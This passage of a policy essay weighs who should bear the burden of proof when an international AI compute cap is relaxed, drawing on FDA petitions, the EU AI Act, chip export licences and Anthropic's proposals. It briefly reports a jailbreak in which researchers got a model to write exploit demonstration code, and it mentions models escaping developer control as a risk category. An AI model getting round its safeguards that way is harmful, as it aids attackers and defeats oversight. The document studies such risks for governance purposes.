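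Another remedy is to give the decision to people without a stake in it. Every government has a stake, but the agreement can make those stakes matter less by setting the threshold. An incumbent's private threshold of 0.2 percent then no longer counts, though the incumbent can still dispute the panel's estimate. Karpf's point about pay suggests that panel members need competitive salaries from a common fund and should be barred from working for AI laboratories for some years afterwards. Such a ban would put off some of the best candidates, because the field has few other employers.

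Deadlines are easier to agree on, but the drug petitions show how companies get around them. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, filed a petition in July 2012, filed another on the same subject in August and withdrew the first in October. The FDA answered 191 days after the first filing, although the limit for one petition was 150. The agency has met most of its deadlines, partly by taking staff from other work, including other petitions that raised safety concerns. The number of petitions rose after the 2007 law.

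The 2007 law also let the FDA dismiss a petition quickly if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. By 2018 the agency had never used this power, because it could rarely establish a company's purpose from the petition. Carrier proposed replacing both conditions with a test of timing, which officials can check. An AI agreement could require each party to file all its objections in one document by a fixed date, and allow later ones only if they contained evidence that didn't exist by then.

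Publicity may have worked better than the deadline. In 2019 the FDA announced that it would examine petitioners' motives more closely, and that if a petition was meant to cause delay, it would refer the petition to the FTC and report it to Congress. In the 2023 financial year it received only four petitions against pending applications, and none delayed an approval. The FDA thinks its new policy may have contributed to the decline but isn't sure the decline will last.

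The remaining remedy is to make those who gain from delay pay for it. American courts do something similar when they order a company to stop an activity before trial. The party that requested the order usually has to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

In the running case, nobody may ever learn whether keeping the cap was wrong, so the payment can't depend on that. Suppose the incumbent that loses 0.2 from a needless restriction must also pay the other parties 0.8 if the cap stays, whether or not development is safe. It should then accept a higher cap whenever the chance that development is dangerous is below about 1 percent, the same threshold as for the group. The money would also go to the states that the cap holds back. The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent, because its richer members have paid since 1991 to help poorer ones replace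 chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The payment would be hard to set because an incumbent would understate its gains from delay. If the payment were too low, the incumbent would pay it to get another year of delay. If every objector had to pay, a poor country that sincerely feared catastrophe might not object. Negotiators could charge only states with leading laboratories and let them provide access to their existing models instead of money, but the agreement most needs those states' signatures.

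## Burdens that shift: presumptions and standards that change over time

An agreement can place the burden of proof on one side at first, then shift it to the other after new evidence, an official's decision or a set date. AI law already has several such arrangements, some in force and some only proposed. Most govern the sale or use of models and chips, not training above a cap, but each could become a treaty clause.

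### A presumption that developers can contest

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it among the models with systemic risk. Developers may try to rebut this presumption. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, but they may still train and sell them.

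Officials don't have to show that such a model is dangerous. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may send arguments with the notification. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires those arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and to demonstrate that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. If they fall short, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider planning a training run well above the threshold knows early that it will have to notify, so it may have to argue about a model it hasn't finished training, much as the third state would.

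The Commission can also designate a model under a separate list of criteria, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider of a designated model may ask for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and may ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose first arguments failed. Negotiators who copy the Act should probably extend the right to all providers, because much of the evidence about a model emerges after people start using it. The requirement for new reasons is also worth copying, since it would stop a party from repeatedly filing the same request or objection.

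The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It must do so when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and that year's amendments to the Act had not changed either article.

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold slowly shifts the burden of proof from developers to the Commission. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate behind the MIRI draft, a developer could match this year's 10^25 FLOP model next year with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The presumption would not apply to the new model, so the Commission would have to make the case for designating it. The largest developers will still cross the threshold because their training runs keep growing, so the shift mostly helps developers just behind them.

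The Act can set a strict test for rebuttal because a provider whose valid rebuttal is rejected only has to do some paperwork and testing. Under a cap, the same mistake would stop the training.

### Chip licences and the presumption of denial

American officials have changed the presumption for some AI chips while keeping the licence requirement. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department generally presumed it would refuse applications. In January 2026, it moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips' performance.

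The change from presumed denial to case-by-case review gave ordinary applications, which would previously have failed, a real chance of approval. The default was still that an exporter could not ship without a licence. The exporter also still had to produce the evidence, but it no longer had to overcome a presumption of denial.

This change followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. It did not result from exporters proving that the chips had become less dangerous. The government tightened its chip restrictions again shortly before the November 2026 summit with Xi.

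If an AI agreement let its council switch between presumptions this way, members could loosen or tighten the cap in practice without voting to change the number. Negotiators who want these switches to depend on evidence would have to specify which findings shift the presumption, and in which direction.

### How Anthropic got two models back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

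The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic says it also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

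The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, citing a letter seen by Bloomberg. On 30 June the department wrote in a second letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

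The government restricted the models on the strength of one report, and Anthropic then had to satisfy officials before they would lift the order. It is less clear what satisfied them. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that the restriction was never needed, while the new classifier suggests that there was a fault and Anthropic fixed it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to security commitments. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

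Another developer in the same position would not know whether to offer evidence, a fix or a promise. Promises of future cooperation are also poor evidence that a current model is safe. A regulator that accepts them can end up lifting restrictions in exchange for things it wants for other reasons.

The restriction still ended far faster than the FDA's dispute over Makena. Anthropic was losing business every day, and it had to block only one narrow technique and convince only one government. The third state would have to answer a much broader question. Even Anthropic's narrow repair had a drawback, because the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests.

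Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. It is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system would rate how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With a published scale, both sides could have argued in June about the jailbreak's severity instead of each other's motives, but companies would be writing the standard that governments use to judge them.

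### From an aviation model to a burden on the government

Anthropic's proposals put the burden of proof in different places. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would go through mandatory testing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet "high standards of safety". An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the rules before an airline can carry passengers in it. By that analogy, the proposal would put the burden on the developer.

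Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. If testers can't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous, Amodei's aviation wording would keep it off the market because it hasn't met the standard, while the framework's wording would allow its sale because nobody has found a significant risk.

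The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, settled the burden of proof in the developer's favor. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

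The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

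Commerce would probably have lost in June under these rules, because the company could have shown the judge weaker models doing the same thing. It is less clear whether the government could have avoided the court. Politico reported that the draft bars any other agency or officer from suspending a model, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place.

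Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's reply to the charge that the draft put too high a burden of proof on Commerce. Cimino wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency but under a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model. He accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that some AI mistakes are permanent, so the government should take a model down first and argue later. In his view it already does this, as it did with Fable 5, but without a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge.

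Others fear government power more. The June order made people in the technology industry worry that officials could cut off their products on a whim. Sacks attacked Amodei's later, stricter plan as regulatory capture. The House's FRONTIER Act, which Hashim prefers to Anthropic's draft, would let the government stop risky models from being deployed.

Both worries have some force, and a rule could address much of each by requiring stronger proof for longer restrictions. American workplace safety law works a little like this. Mowshowitz notes that officials can ask a court for a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Under an AI agreement, one credible report might be enough to suspend a training run for thirty days. Keeping it suspended for a year would require a finding that the danger exceeded the agreed threshold, which would prevent a false alarm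 from delaying a developer for years.

The word "imminent" would cause problems under any procedure. Parties with a 1 percent threshold would refuse a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe, but few judges would call that risk imminent, especially while the model was still in training. The standard suits a known attack that is about to happen much better than an uncertain danger from a future system.

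Anthropic's draft would also make the standard hard to change. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override some state laws, so stronger rules on those points would have to come from Congress. Under the EU's Act, by contrast, officials can update the threshold. Amodei has since moved toward more flexibility. He wrote in November that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

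### A hold that ends on its own

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build better ones. Nobody would have to prove anything during that time, and the company could then go ahead. The restriction would therefore lift by default, and the delay would apply to safe and unsafe models alike.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and Amodei said it might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors. Unlike the 14-day version, the company's six-week delay to its next model will be extended if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers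 for misuse improve, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Both the delay and the pause stay in place until Anthropic itself is satisfied.

Amodei called the waiting period "a control rod" for the automation of AI research, like the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would add a year or two, much more than the waiting period alone would add on these figures. The figures depend on one model of a process that nobody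 has observed, but the explanation for the small effect is plausible.

The 60-day wait could be more useful as time for inspection, like the 30 days the FDA has to object to a drug trial. Amodei's plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and evaluators could check that assessment during the wait. They would then need the power to extend the wait, because otherwise it would end on schedule even if they found a problem on day 59. His separate suggestion that governments be able to block risky training might supply that power.

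A company could get around a timed hold without breaking it. Anthropic's version covers any model that "advances the frontier", so a company might describe a new model as a minor update, or release its improvements in pieces too small to count. Negotiators could instead start the hold whenever effective compute had grown by a fixed factor, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim about the frontier.

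### One request under four clauses

We can now consider the third state's request under four versions of the agreement. Its system has passed the weaker safety test, which wrongly passes 20 percent of unsafe systems, and the panel estimates the danger at 2.3 percent. The parties have agreed on a threshold of 1 percent.

In the first version, the applicant must show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent. In the second, the cap lapses unless the keepers show that the chance of danger is at least 80 percent. In the third, an applicant that files a passing test result gains a presumption of safety, and the keepers must then bring evidence and persuade the panel that the chance of danger is above 1 percent. In the fourth, the applicant carries the burden until the end of year eight, when the burden moves to the keepers, who must meet the 80 percent standard.

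The table shows what happens to the cap at 2.3 percent and at three other estimates.

| Clause | Danger 0.6% | Danger 2.3% | Danger 30% | Danger 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden on relaxation | Rises | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Burden on continuation, 80% standard | Rises | Rises | Rises | Stays |
| Applicant files a test, then the keepers must answer | Rises | Stays if the keepers prove their case, otherwise rises | Stays if the keepers prove their case, otherwise rises | Stays if the keepers prove their case, otherwise rises |
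| Burden moves to the keepers after year eight | Rises | Stays, then rises after year eight | Stays, then rises after year eight | Stays |

The wording matters little when the danger is very low, but a great deal when it is between 1 and 80 percent. Using the earlier figures for the two errors, raising the cap when the danger is 2.3 percent has an expected loss of about 2.3, while keeping it for good has an expected loss of about 1. Placing the burden on those who want to keep the cap therefore gives the worse result by the parties' own values. This is due more to the 80 percent standard than to who carries the burden, since those who want to keep the cap would win if they had to show only that the danger is above 1 percent.

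At 2.3 percent, a clause that puts the burden of proof on whoever seeks to relax the restrictions gives the result the parties' threshold requires. An incumbent can exploit this clause by withholding its records and casting doubt on each new test.

**Burden on continuation.** If only those who want to keep the cap need evidence, the applicant gains from silence. The third state could stop testing, refuse inspectors and keep quiet about any incident. The cap would rise even if the panel put the probability of danger at, say, 60 percent.

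Suppose the burden of proof falls first on the applicant, then shifts to the states that want to keep the cap. The third state, as applicant, tells the panel that its test wrongly passes only 5 percent of unsafe systems, which would put the danger at 0.6 percent. The United States has old records showing that the true figure is 20 percent, which puts the danger at 2.3 percent. The cap stays if the United States discloses the records and rises if it keeps them secret. If the burden had stayed on the applicant, the United States could have withheld the records and said that nobody knew how good the test was.

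The clause works badly if nobody knows the test's error rate, because those who want to keep the restriction then lose for failing to produce evidence that doesn't exist. It also favors governments with large laboratories over cautious states without them, so the agreement's technical body would need a duty to file evidence too.

An applicant would look for the easiest test that counts. Negotiators could prevent this by naming the tests in advance and requiring two that fail in different ways before the presumption applies. The keepers might submit many weak studies to the panel. Whether this works depends on what it takes to remove the presumption. In American federal courts, a presumption in a civil case usually requires the other side only to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion stays where it was. If an AI agreement copied that rule, a modest filing by the keepers could return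 the whole burden to the third state. The clause as written here also requires them to persuade the panel, so submitting a large number of studies would not be enough.

A clause could shift the burden of proof after year eight from those who want to raise a cap to those who want to keep it. The same evidence would then leave the cap in place in year six but let it rise after year eight. Supporters of such a clause could say that those who want to keep the cap had eight years to study the danger and should have findings by then. That is fair if they blocked the research, but not if they lack findings because the research was hard.

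The date also helps states that doubt their own systems. If the third state retook the same test and the test's errors were independent, it would have about a 93 percent chance of passing, and a pass would lower the danger to about 0.5 percent. A state that trusted its system would take the test now and get its higher cap in year six, but a state with private reasons to expect a failure would do better to wait two years, when it would no longer need a result.

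Parties that want to keep the cap could try to avoid the date by swapping the cap for a nearly identical one in year eight and restarting the count, much as the EU was accused of relabelling its hormone ban. To prevent this, negotiators could tie the date to the banned range of computation, whatever the parties later call the rule.

A safer version would, after year eight, shift only the duty to bring evidence and leave the 1 percent threshold unchanged. Those who want to keep the cap would have to open their records and defend their estimate of the danger, but the cap would stay in place if they could support an estimate of 2.3 percent. Negotiators could also pause the eight-year count for any applicant that refuses a test the panel has asked for, so that the applicant gains nothing by waiting.
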